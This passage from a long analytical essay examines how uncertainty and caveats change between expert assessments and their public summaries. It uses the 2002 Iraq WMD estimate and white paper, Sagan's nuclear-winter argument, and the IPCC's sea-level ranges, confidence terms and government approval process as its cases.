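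The change of date is harder to defend. The white paper's range, "the last half of the decade", could begin in 2005. In the secret estimate, a bomb between 2005 and 2007 was "a much less likely scenario", which required Iraq to obtain suitable centrifuge tubes in the year the estimate was written and to have everything else it needed already. The white paper's range covers both this scenario and the likelier one, but omits the condition and the warning that the earlier date was much less likely.

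Those tubes were the main physical evidence. The Senate Intelligence Committee says Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, each 81 millimetres wide and 900 millimetres long. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium used in bombs. They called Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes, magnets and machine tools "compelling evidence" of a programme to enrich uranium.

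Two departments dissented in the secret text. The Department of Energy, whose technical experts found the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, given how many Iraq wanted, how it had tested them and how little it did to keep the purchase secret. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort towards them. But it did not find "a compelling case" that he was pursuing them in a comprehensive way, and it declined to predict when he might succeed.

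In the white paper, the drafters reduced the dispute over the tubes to "some believe that these tubes are probably intended for conventional weapons programs". Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own technical specialists. The State Department's intelligence bureau had a wider dissent, but the only sign of it was the statement that "most analysts" thought Iraq was rebuilding its programme. Just before the line about the doubters, the drafters wrote that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". This was close to what the bureau believed, but readers could not tell from it that the bureau found the evidence inadequate.

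The drafters softened the claim about the tubes in one respect, changing "compelling evidence" to "of significant concern". But Vice President Dick Cheney had already called the tubes "irrefutable evidence" in a speech in September 2002, as Barstow, Broad and Gerth (2004) reported in *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. His certainty cannot have come from the estimate by way of the white paper, because he spoke before either came out.

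### What the Senate found

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in a July 2004 report. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by removing the caveats. Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had cut phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons", because the white paper would represent the whole government. But the National Security Archive notes that the white paper had the seal of the Director of Central Intelligence on its cover.

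Someone also added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to the white paper's sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons. The committee asked George Tenet, the director, and Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the estimate, but neither knew who was responsible, according to a committee aide.

Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". The comparison mostly supports him, but "all" is too strong, because the white paper also omits some alarming judgements. The analysts had put even odds on Iraq having smallpox as a weapon, thought it had probably engineered new biological agents, and warned that a desperate Saddam might help al-Qaeda to attack the United States. The white paper also omits their reassuring judgement that Iraq seemed, for the time being, to be holding back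 from terrorist attacks on the United States. Tenet explained in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* that the agencies had left out their judgements on when Saddam would use his weapons partly to avoid showing him what they expected. That is a real reason to leave some judgements out, but it does not explain why the drafters removed "we judge" from the sentences they kept.

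Even a faithful summary of the estimate would have misled people, because the analysts themselves had claimed too much certainty, as in the Reactor Safety Study. They had told the government with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the estimate's central judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said in 2004 that the assessments were wrong.

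### Who changed the wording

Intelligence officials made the changes that investigators could trace. They began an unclassified paper on Iraq in May 2002, at the request of the president's National Security Council, and merged it with declassified parts of the estimate that autumn. After a year of work, the Senate staff could not say how the main differences between the paper and the estimate arose.

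Work on the white paper began early, which complicates comparing it with the estimate. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a July 2002 draft of the white paper that already contained the final version's illustrations and much of its argument. Some of the blunt sentences may therefore be older than the hedged ones in the estimate, in which case nobody removed a hedge from them. The officials' own account of deleting "we" shows that they removed hedges from other sentences.

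Prados, a historian, found that every change between July and October strengthened the charges against Iraq, and that the changes closely followed comments from a Pentagon policy office. He concluded that the CIA had rewritten the paper to suit the administration. The match is suspicious but doesn't prove this, because the agencies completed the secret estimate between the two versions, and the new charges could have come from that estimate.

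The official inquiries found no direct pressure on the analysts. When Senate Intelligence Committee staff asked analysts whether anyone had pressed them to alter their assessments, "not a single analyst answered 'yes'". According to the Arms Control Association, a separate commission on weapons intelligence reported in 2005 that it had also "found no evidence" of such pressure, but added that analysts worked in an environment that "did not encourage skepticism". Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), a critique of that commission, quotes its remark that the daily reports to the president seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep him interested.

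Members of the Senate committee disagreed about what the lack of evidence meant. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reports that Rockefeller complained that the committee's report did not fully explain the "environment of intense pressure" on officials whose superiors had already publicly announced their conclusions, while Roberts saw no evidence of undue pressure on anyone. Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer whom Prados quotes, thought that analysts were unlikely to admit to slanting their work and that successful pressure is usually subtle. Pillar may be right, but no inquiry could rule out pressure that leaves no trace.

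When the inquiries asked about pressure, they mainly asked whether analysts had changed their judgements. The white paper's hedges disappeared during editing, after the analysts had written their judgements down, so an analyst could truthfully deny any pressure and still find his caveats missing from the public version.

### The argument from precaution

Sagan defended his warning in Parade. Scientists normally avoid claiming more than they can prove, which they call conservatism. But with billions of lives at stake, he asked, "where does conservatism lie", in assuming that things will be better than the calculations suggest or worse? He pointed out that experts had underestimated nuclear weapons before. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll exploded with about double the expected force and dropped fallout on islanders more than 200 kilometres away, and nobody realised until 1973 that large explosions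 would damage the ozone layer.

This is a good argument for acting before the science is settled. Suppose there were one chance in ten that the smoke from a war would starve two billion people. The expected toll would be 200 million deaths on top of those from the bombs, and a government would be reckless to ignore it. Resources' *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter* similarly argues that governments should consider what nuclear winter meant for policy, because researchers broadly agreed that some version of it would follow an attack, even though they disagreed about thresholds and duration. Sagan could also say in his defence that he had published the limits of his work in the same season, where scientists and officials were most likely to look.

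But the argument works just as well with the hedges left in. A one in ten chance of mass starvation is frightening enough, even if no one has shown that it would happen. Dropping "very rough" from a threshold might even make people less careful, because an arsenal slightly below it would look safe. The size of the danger also does not settle whether it is ethical to drop a hedge to make people listen.

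The same reasoning can fail, as it did over Iraq. American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's weapons work in the 1980s, and Prados believes that the agencies overcompensated in 2002. They too had learned from experience to assume the worst. But a mistake about Iraq meant a war fought over weapons that did not exist, whereas following Sagan's advice if he was wrong meant a smaller nuclear arsenal, which seemed a serious loss only to people who thought that large arsenals kept the peace. When both acting and waiting could kill many people, a government has to know how likely the danger is. The public would have learned this from the words "we judge", the dates and the named dissents in the estimate.

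## The case that consensus makes assessments too cautious

Carl Sagan thought that scientists' usual conservatism was a poor guide when billions of lives were at stake. Thirty years later, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that the same habit had weakened the IPCC's warnings. They proposed that scientists err "on the side of least drama", tending to choose a less alarming estimate when the evidence allows several. If they are right, an assessment can understate a risk even when no sponsor wants it to.

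### Why scientists might avoid drama

Scientists' idea of good conduct partly explains this caution. They value restraint and distrust emotion, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a startling claim than a dull one. Their usual statistical test also favors caution, because it limits how often they report an effect that isn't there, typically to one time in 20, but not how often they miss a real one.

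Fear of ridicule also makes scientists more cautious. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring, after they measured high levels of a chlorine compound that helps destroy ozone. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons, although the scientists had only said that a hole could form. A NASA spokesman promised that the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

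Some scientists believe that such attacks changed what their colleagues wrote. The ozone chemist Neil Harris thought that authors had grown more careful after industry vilified Ben Santer, who led the 1995 chapter on the human influence on climate. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse in 2009 that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often bleaker than those in IPCC reports. In an article on what he called scientific reticence, the climate modeller James Hansen (2007) recalled a lawyer challenging him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions continued unchecked. He could not immediately think of one, although he had sensed deep concern in conversations and emails with the relevant scientists. These accounts suggest a gap between private and public estimates,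 but they are impressions and don't show how large it was.

Brysse and colleagues think outside pressure explains only part of this caution, because they found the same tendency where nobody had money or votes at stake. In the 1980s many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because their profession had long preferred gradual causes to catastrophes. On this view, critics of climate science reinforce a caution that scientists already have.

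The need to agree may strengthen the effect. Suppose that five experts expect the sea to rise by 20, 40, 50, 60 and 150 cm. Their average is 64 cm. If they can agree only by dropping the highest and lowest figures, the average falls to 50 cm. It falls even though they treated both extremes alike and nobody acted out of fear, because the highest figure was much further from the others than the lowest was. Brysse and colleagues also argue that groups are more willing to drop a dramatic figure than a reassuring one.

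Their evidence for a pattern comes from earlier comparisons of forecasts with measurements. In 2001 the ICPP had predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated. But the IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming than followed, and its 2007 claims about hurricanes were slightly firmer than those of a later expert review. The underestimates are also not all independent. The oceans absorbed more heat than scientists had calculated, and because warm water expands, that error accounts for part of the error in sea level.

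### What the 2007 sea-level range left out

The best example of the least-drama argument is the IPCC's sea-level projection of February 2007. The *Summary for Policymakers* projected that by the 2090s the sea would be 18 to 59 cm higher than at the end of the twentieth century. The low figure came from the scenario with the least warming and the high figure from the one with the most.

The report estimated sea-level rise by adding up four things: the expansion of warmer water, the melting of mountain glaciers, the balance between snowfall and surface melting on the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, and the speed at which those ice sheets flow into the sea. There was no good way to predict the last. In the years before the report, several of the glaciers that drain the ice sheets had sped up, and existing models could not reproduce this. Some had lost the floating ice shelves that held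 them back, and meltwater trickling through cracks may have made others slide more easily.

The IPCC (2007) chapter therefore estimated how much the faster flow had added to sea level between 1993 and 2003 and assumed that it would continue at that rate. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, worked through the effect on RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists. In the hottest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from warmer water, 12 cm from glaciers, minus 3 cm from the ice sheets' surfaces (because the models expected more snow in Antarctica) and plus 3 cm from faster flow, for a total of 40 cm. The two ice-sheet figures cancelled out, so the ice sheets added nothing to the total, although Greenland and West Antarctica hold enough ice to raise the sea by about 13 metres.

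The assessment also considered two other assumptions. If the glaciers' acceleration was temporary, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. If the flow increased in step with the temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The assessment judged that too little was known to say which was more likely.

They could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning attached, presented several rough estimates side by side, or called their figures a probable lower bound, according to Brysse and colleagues. They considered the rough estimates but rejected them, partly because the research was new and had not yet passed peer review. Several authors later said in interviews that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be so, and write that "only time will tell" whether the range was too low.

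The IPCC had also become less certain about West Antarctica since its previous report. In 2001 it had considered a collapse of that ice sheet this century "very unlikely", but in 2007 it reported no consensus on how large the effects of faster ice flow might be. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, traced the change through interviews and IPCC documents. They attributed it partly to new information, which doesn't count as drift, and partly to how the IPCC had chosen its authors and how those authors worked together, which does.

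The assessment was cautious in that it put no number on something its authors did not understand. For a coastal engineer, caution means building the wall higher when the science is unclear. Because the assessment left out what could not be calculated, it gave the engineer a lower and narrower range than its authors' own doubts justified. Only a few sentences beside the table explained that limitation.

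### How the caveat changed, and what readers did with it

Those sentences became stronger shortly before publication. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006) contains the text the scientists submitted to governments for approval in Paris three months later.

| | Draft, October 2006 | Approved text, February 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the hottest scenario | 43 cm, with a range of 28 to 58 cm | 26 to 59 cm, with no central estimate |
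| Comparison with the 2001 report | Projections are "smaller" | Midpoints are within 10% of the 2001 averages |
| Effect if ice flow increases with temperature | Adds 10 to 25% of the central estimate, or 4 to 11 cm in the hottest scenario | Adds 10 to 20 cm to the top of the ranges |
| Limit on what is known | Understanding is too limited to judge the likelihood | The same, but also too limited for a best estimate or an upper bound, and "larger values cannot be excluded" |

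The approved version is both more hedged and more alarming. This counts against the idea that political scrutiny makes a text milder, since the scientists wrote the milder text before the governments met. We can't tell from the comparison who asked for each change, and the scientists may have proposed some of them. Rahmstorf reports that the scientists told delegates in Paris that the new central estimates were slightly higher than the old ones when compared like for like. If so, the draft's word "smaller" was misleading, and it was right to remove it.

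The German delegation failed to get two further changes. It wanted to take the figure for ice flow out of the range and discuss it only in the text. The numbers would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known exactly what they covered. One reason the authors gave for refusing was that they could not recalculate the range quickly, so the refusal was partly due to a deadline and can't be explained by scientists' temperament alone. The delegation also wanted the summary to mention that the models underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 mm a year for 1961 to 2003 when the measured rate was 1.8 mm. That comparison appeared only in the main report.

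Many journalists and bloggers took the range as good news. Some wrote that the IPCC had cut its projection from 88 cm, the highest figure in the 2001 report, to 59 cm. Others gave the new figure as 43 cm, the central estimate from the draft, and so compared the top of one range with the middle of another.

Even the first comparison, between 88 cm and 59 cm, was wrong. The 88 cm included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice. Without it, the top of the 2001 range was 70 cm for 2100, or 65 cm for 2095, the date used in the new report. The 2001 range was also meant to cover 95% of the possibilities and the new one only 90%. Adjusting for this lowers the top by another 3 cm, so the correct comparison was between 62 cm and 59 cm. The expected rise had barely changed, and scientists had become less sure about the ice.

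Some people who reused the range kept the caveat. *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a graphic from the environmental information centre GRID-Arendal, extended the bar upwards to allow for faster ice flow and quoted the warning about larger values. Anyone who read the text around the table could find the caveat, but a newspaper needs one number, and the one it could take from the table was 59.

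Later reports gave higher figures. In 2013 the IPCC included changes in ice flow in its main range and projected a rise of 26 to 82 cm by the last two decades of the century. In 2021 it projected 28 to 101 cm by 2100 and added that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres with very high emissions. The figures are only roughly comparable because the periods and scenarios differ. Still, adding the 20 cm from the 2007 caveat to the 59 cm gives 79 cm, close to the top of the 2013 range, so a reader who had taken the caveat into account would have had little to revise in 2013.

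The increase does not prove that the IPCC understated what it knew in 2007, because glaciologists built better models in the meantime. Rahmstorf argued that anyone planning for the risk needed a wider range than 18 to 59 cm, but he did not claim that the IPCC's estimates were wrong.

### Counting the cautious words

One range cannot establish a general habit of caution, so Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted the IPCC's official confidence and likelihood terms across the 2013 physical-science volume, excluding its introductory chapter. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019) reports 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms. It groups opposites together, because "very unlikely" expresses as much certainty that something will not happen as "very likely" does that it will.

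Most of the ratings were in the middle. In the policymakers' summary, 59% of the 136 confidence terms were "medium" or lower, and 58% of the 120 likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The most certain ratings did not exceed 8% in any part of the volume. On a scale from one to five, average confidence stayed between 3.1 and 3.5 in both the chapters and the summaries, so the ratings do not appear to have become more cautious as findings moved into the summaries.

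Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and offer three explanations:

- The IPCC's guidance encourages authors to report unlikely but damaging outcomes and lets them state established facts without a rating.
- The climate is complicated, and one well-established effect can have many uncertain causes. The 2013 summary states as a fact that the planet is gaining heat, then rates ten contributors to this separately, six of them at medium or low confidence.
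- People who dispute climate change attack any mistake, which gives authors a reason to play safe. The researchers call this "seepage".

Neither of the first two explanations involves understatement. An author who gives low confidence to a poorly understood effect of dust on clouds is describing the evidence correctly. The researchers' case for seepage relies partly on a study that found the IPCC's language more cautious than that of a rival panel organised by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that attacks climate science. But the IPCC could be more cautious than that panel and still be too bold, or exactly right.

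The count also leaves out many of the IPCC's surest claims, because established facts carry no rating. Suppose an assessment has 100 findings, of which 40 are stated as plain facts, 30 are rated "high" or "very high" confidence, and 30 are rated "medium" or "low". Someone who counts only the ratings will report that half the findings have medium confidence or less, when the true share is 30%. In the 2013 policymakers' summary, nine of the 19 highlighted statements had no rating.

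A low share of "very high confidence" ratings shows too much caution only if the evidence supported more confidence, and counting words cannot establish that. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues admit that they do not know whether a formal survey of experts would have produced different ratings. The same month, they described the work for a wider audience in a ConservationBytes blog post. *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) calls the IPCC's language "overly conservative", where the paper had said "remarkably". The researchers themselves thus turned a description of tone into a finding of error without adding evidence.

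### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC has also claimed far too much. In its 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, it stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers that size cannot melt so fast. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced the claim's origin.

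The IPCC chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation organisation. WWF had relied on a 1999 magazine article about an unpublished study by an Indian glaciologist. The chapter's next sentence predicted that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. This resembled an estimate from 1996, but that estimate was for 2350 and covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions. Someone had apparently miscopied 2350 as 2035 and applied a worldwide figure to a single mountain range. The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the claim was poorly substantiated.

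If assessments reliably avoided drama, the process should have stopped this claim early, because it was far more dramatic than anything in the scientific literature. The error does not refute Brysse and colleagues, however, because they were writing mainly about the physical-science volumes, and it appeared in a regional chapter of a different volume. It also did not reach the policymakers' summary. The claim may have survived because too few glaciologists looked at it, in which case it bypassed the consensus process.

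The InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010, found more broadly that the 2007 policymakers' summary on impacts had given high confidence to statements that rested on little evidence. One was that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. The council also objected to high confidence ratings for conclusions too vague to test. Counting confidence terms would have made the summary look bold without showing which ratings were well founded.

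The 2007 assessment therefore erred in both directions. Physical scientists left a danger out of their main range because they could not model it, and the impacts group accepted alarming claims without checking them properly. A general tendency toward caution or alarmism at the IPCC cannot explain both errors.

### What would show understatement

Later measurements are the best test of whether assessments are too cautious. If the IPCC's 90% ranges are well calibrated, about one result in 20 should fall above its range and one in 20 below. If one in four fell above, the IPCC would have been understating the risks. Likewise, if nearly everything it had called "likely" came true, it should have used a stronger term. The test needs enough forecasts that do not all depend on the same few quantities, and many of the important ones cannot be checked until the end of the century.

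A quicker method is to ask experts separately. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of sea-level specialists by Benjamin Horton and others, in which the low end of the likely rise was more than 10 cm above the IPCC's figure. The survey is better evidence of understatement than any word count, although specialists who choose to respond may be more worried than those who don't.

Even this cannot separate the effect of reaching agreement from that of choosing different experts. Researchers would need estimates from the same people before and after they met to do that. The private notes that the IPCC's 2010 guidance recommended could supply the earlier estimates. If the agreed figure were regularly lower than the median private estimate, the pressure to agree would be the most likely cause.

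## The case that selection explains the change: how findings reach IPCC summaries

On the selection view, a summary sounds more certain than the chapters behind it because its authors use its few pages for the findings they are most confident in and leave the weaker findings, with their hedges, in the chapters. This explanation doesn't require anxious sponsors, keen campaigners or nervous scientists.

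### How omission raises certainty

Suppose a chapter contains 60 rated findings, 20 with low confidence and 40 with high confidence. The authors have room for 32 in the policymakers' summary, and they choose 2 low-confidence findings and 30 high-confidence ones. A third of the chapter's findings have low confidence, but only 6% of the summary's do. If the authors had chosen without regard to confidence, the summary would have included about 11 low-confidence findings.

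By the IPCC's 2005 numbers, a high-confidence finding has about 8 chances in 10 of being right, and a low-confidence finding about 2 in 10. A reader should therefore expect about 60% of the chapter's findings to be right, and about 76% of the summary's. The summary is the better source for facts to rely on, but it makes scientists' understanding of the subject look better than it is, even though every sentence is copied faithfully.

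Selection of this kind isn't drift, because it doesn't change how certain any claim is. If selection were the whole explanation, every finding in a summary would also appear in a chapter with the same rating, which anyone can check.

### Low ratings in three special reports

Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, looked for this pattern in three IPCC special reports, which are shorter assessments of a single topic. The reports covered 1.5°C of warming (2018), land (2019), and the oceans and ice (2019). Janzwood counted the IPCC's official terms for evidence, agreement, confidence and likelihood in the chapters' main text, the chapters' executive summaries and the summaries for policymakers.

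Terms expressing low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but nearly disappeared from the executive summaries and the policymakers' summaries. Yet the policymakers' summaries in the two 2019 reports had about 11 official certainty terms per page, compared with an average of 4.3 in the 2007 assessment. The IPCC was hedging more often than before, but mostly with terms that expressed confidence in the finding.

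Low ratings were already less common in the executive summaries, which chapter authors write and governments do not negotiate line by line. Delegates in the approval session therefore cannot have removed most of the missing ratings. This is the best evidence for the selection view, because it means scientists made most of the change.

The pattern doesn't hold for every IPCC report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found that average confidence in the 2013 physical-science volume was about the same in the chapters as in the policymakers' summary. A short summary can evidently include many of the chapters' lower-confidence findings.

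In an earlier study, published in 2017, Katharine Mach and others compared the 2007 assessment with that of 2013 and 2014. By Janzwood's account, they found that in the later assessment IPCC authors used more uncertainty terms, preferred the confidence scale more often and put fewer low-certainty statements in the policymakers' summaries. They counted terms only in the policymakers' summaries and executive summaries, so they could see how the summaries changed between assessments, but not how much low-certainty material from the chapters each summary left out.

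Those two comparisons can give opposite results without contradicting each other. For example, one assessment might have 30 low-confidence findings in its chapters and one in its summary, while the next has 60 in its chapters and three in its summary. The number in the summary would triple, but the second summary would still omit 95% of the low-confidence findings in the chapters. So even if newer summaries include more low-confidence findings than older ones, there could still be heavy selection within each report.

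### Merged claims and late ratings

Some summary sentences also have no counterpart in the chapter with the same rating. Janzwood found many cases where a chapter made two claims, each with its own rating, and the executive summary combined them into one broader claim with a single rating. IPCC authors confirmed in interviews that this was common practice. One said their team was very careful to keep a clear "line of sight" from the combined claim to the evidence in the chapter.

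Merging findings can remove low ratings without dropping any subject matter. Combining ten of the invented chapter's low-confidence findings with ten high-confidence ones, and giving each of the ten combined claims medium confidence, would leave 50 findings, ten of them with low confidence. The low-confidence share would fall from 33% to 20%. A count of terms cannot distinguish this effect from selection.

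A combined claim should have its own rating, and a medium rating may be correct for a broad statement based on one strong and one weak finding. But the reader can no longer tell which finding is weak, as happened with the dam.

Authors also switch scales between the chapters and the summary. In the chapters, they often rate evidence and agreement separately. Those ratings almost disappeared from the three summaries for policymakers, where between 79 and 98.5% of the ratings were confidence terms. Most authors Janzwood interviewed treated the change as a simple conversion. By the IPCC's table, "limited evidence, high agreement" becomes "medium confidence". Readers who see only "medium confidence" miss a useful warning that experts agree about something they have hardly studied.

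Two interviewees did not think the scales were equivalent. One explained that a statement about evidence and agreement only describes the literature, whereas giving a confidence rating means "owning" the judgement. If that is right, summary authors commit to a claim more firmly than chapter authors did, even when they follow the conversion table exactly. Janzwood disagrees, because authors must already use their own judgement to decide what counts as enough research or good research.

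The order in which authors work poses a bigger problem for the simple account of selection. The arithmetic depends on authors rating their findings first and then choosing among them. But some of Janzwood's interviewees said their teams wrote the text without ratings and added them once they knew which findings were likely to go into the executive summary. An author who has already decided that a finding is important enough for the summary may rate it more generously. Janzwood does not show that anyone did so, but advises authors to rate findings from the start.

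### Why authors leave weak findings out

Janzwood conducted 14 interviews with authors from two chapters of the land report and two of the oceans report, and with members of the IPCC's governing bureau who trained and supported authors. The interviewees had recently been through the approval of their summaries for policymakers. Only two had worked on a physical-science volume, so the answers mainly describe how people in the other two working groups think.

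All of them agreed that a policymakers' summary should mostly present the best-established knowledge. Nobody had expressly discouraged them from including low-confidence findings, but space was short. One described a "reality check" in which the team asked why it would include a low-confidence issue at all. The IPCC's written guidance also reserves "low" and "very low" confidence findings for areas of major concern.

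That exception matters because a summary that dropped every weakly supported finding would also leave out possible disasters. The interviewees said that they sometimes included a low-certainty statement when policymakers were particularly interested in it, but that its author had to defend it vigorously. A high-confidence finding doesn't need the same defense, so whether a weak finding is included may depend partly on how stubborn its author is.

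Some authors also had the governments in mind. One said that they wanted only the most robust messages because governments had to approve the summary. This author said that delegates given a list of low-confidence statements could "rightly ask" why the scientists were telling them about such things, and imagined them saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know."

The selection and pressure views overlap. An author who leaves out a finding because delegates might object has responded to pressure, even if no delegate ever speaks, and the drafts would show no deletion.

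However, a delegate who asks for firm findings may only want information that a ministry can use. The request becomes advocacy if it is selective, for instance if the delegate demands high confidence for findings about the cost of fossil fuels but accepts low confidence for findings about the cost of replacing them. The interviews contain no evidence that governments did this, and an interviewee who thinks delegates "rightly" object to weak findings probably did not feel bullied.

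Much of the inconsistency in the ratings has mundane causes. The interviewees blamed lack of time more than anything else, and some admitted to "sloppiness". Authors do IPCC work on evenings and weekends, on top of their normal jobs, and special reports have shorter deadlines than the main assessments.

### What happens to a draft in front of governments

Governments see the draft of the policymakers' summary once the chapters are complete. They send written comments, and the authors revise the draft in response. Delegates and authors then meet for several days, and sometimes nights, to go through it sentence by sentence until every government accepts the wording. The authors propose any new wording, which must agree with the chapters. Because governments have accepted the wording, they cannot easily disown the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chairman, told a United Nations summit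 in 2009 that governments had approved the report and had "full ownership of its contents". *Governmental approval*, a chapter by Kari De Pryck, starts from this remark.

One might expect 195 governments with a veto each to cut a text down to the little they can all accept. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, found the opposite. They compared the drafts sent to governments with the final versions of eight policymakers' summaries, four from the 2007 assessment and four from that of 2013 and 2014. All eight grew, by between 17 and 53%. The researchers also measured individual passages that had been politically sensitive in the later assessment:

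| Passage | Words in draft | Words in approved text |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent pause in surface warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon dioxide emissions and climate targets (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic damage (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate treaty's objective (2014 synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

The 2014 summary on cutting emissions also lost three figures that showed emissions by countries' region or income group, which bears on who should pay for cuts. So the sensitive material that shrank most was about what countries owe one another, while passages about the physical climate grew.

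A box about the treaty's objective disappeared from the synthesis report, but a similar box in the 2014 summary on impacts survived long discussions and grew by a third. Political sensitivity alone therefore did not determine the outcome. Mach and colleagues think the mood of a session and the skill of the scientists who chair it also matter.

Length is a poor measure of certainty, since authors can double a passage by adding either evidence or doubts. The researchers got better evidence by classifying the purpose of all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts. They assigned each revision up to two purposes, such as clarity, scientific rigour or policy relevance. The authors had made 598 of the revisions in response to written comments, before the session began.

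Changing how strongly a statement was qualified made up only 5% of the purposes recorded for revisions. But because most revisions had two purposes, as many as 89 of the 886 revisions, or one in ten, may have altered a qualification. The delegates and authors made 34 of these during the session. The totals don't show whether the statements became firmer or weaker, so governments may have pushed consistently in one direction or cancelled each other out.

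Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the summary they classified. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* His involvement helped them understand why a sentence had changed, but a critic of the process might have labelled some changes "political" where the researchers chose "policy relevance".

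Governments seem to fight more often over whether a finding should appear than over its uncertainty term. Janzwood's interviewees said that approval sessions seldom dwelt on specific terms. The 2021 dispute over calling faster warming on land "virtually certain" was an exception.

One example is the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before the world passes a given temperature. It raises the question of who may emit the rest. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions at the 2013 session, and it was reportedly the last part of the summary to win approval, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea entered the IPCC's reports. The chapter's authors had learned of the resistance from review comments and rumours, so they prepared each sentence with it in mind rather than leave the finding out. The finding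 survived, and the approved passage was almost twice as long as the draft.

### Whose comments authors accept

Government influence is easier to see in the written comments than in the session, because the IPCC publishes the comments. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments comment most where their national interests are at stake. Oil production predicts some of this commenting, but so do vulnerability to climate change, carbon-intensive farming and high beef consumption. The researchers do not assume bad faith. A government may comment to protect an industry or to correct a global statement that does not fit local conditions.

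In a working paper, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined what happened to 3,646 comments from national governments on the draft of the 2022 policymakers' summary on cutting emissions. IPCC authors changed the text in response to 31% of the comments, and 8% of the comments led to a deletion.

Each part of the summary cites the chapters behind it, so the researchers could identify which authors were responsible for answering a comment and check how many of them worked in the country that had sent it. When about a third were academics from that country, the authors were around 20 percentage points more likely to accept the comment than when none were. The estimate accounts for differences in how well governments write comments and in how many changes each passage attracts. The link with deletions was weaker, and the researchers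 found no clear link for authors who worked in ministries or companies.

If governments were giving orders, their own employees should have been the most likely to comply. Crippa and Bayer therefore suspect that academics are thinking of their careers, since governments award research money and prestigious appointments. But academics may also find it easier to see the point of a comment about the country where they work, particularly if they know the policies and data it refers to.

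Crippa and Bayer tried to reproduce the result in an experiment with 167 current or former IPCC authors. They showed participants invented draft statements and government comments, and varied the country named as the source of each comment. One comment asked for "high confidence" to become "medium-to-high confidence". Participants did not favour their own governments. Crippa and Bayer note that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and that IPCC authors normally decide as a team, with access to the full report. They thought of some of these explanations only after seeing the result, so the effect of nationality remains a plausible finding from one report.

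Even a firm result would not show that governments made the summary more or less certain, because the 31% includes any change of substance. For example, in an exchange typical of ordinary peer review, the United States asked why solar panels had a smaller share of the electricity market than onshore wind turbines of the same total capacity, and the authors added that the turbines produce about twice as much electricity. India asked them to delete the word "potential", and they did. Depending on the sentence, this removed a hedge or an unnecessary adjective, but the coding treats it like any other deletion.

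### Whether firm findings are easier to approve

The author who imagined delegates asking for "the things you know" assumed that governments would accept firm findings more readily. Crippa and Bayer cite *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025), by the political scientist Zuhad Hai, which casts doubt on this. Hai used the meeting reports of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that records who says what at environmental talks. The reports cover 574 statements in the six main policymakers' summaries approved in the 2013–14 and 2021–22 rounds.

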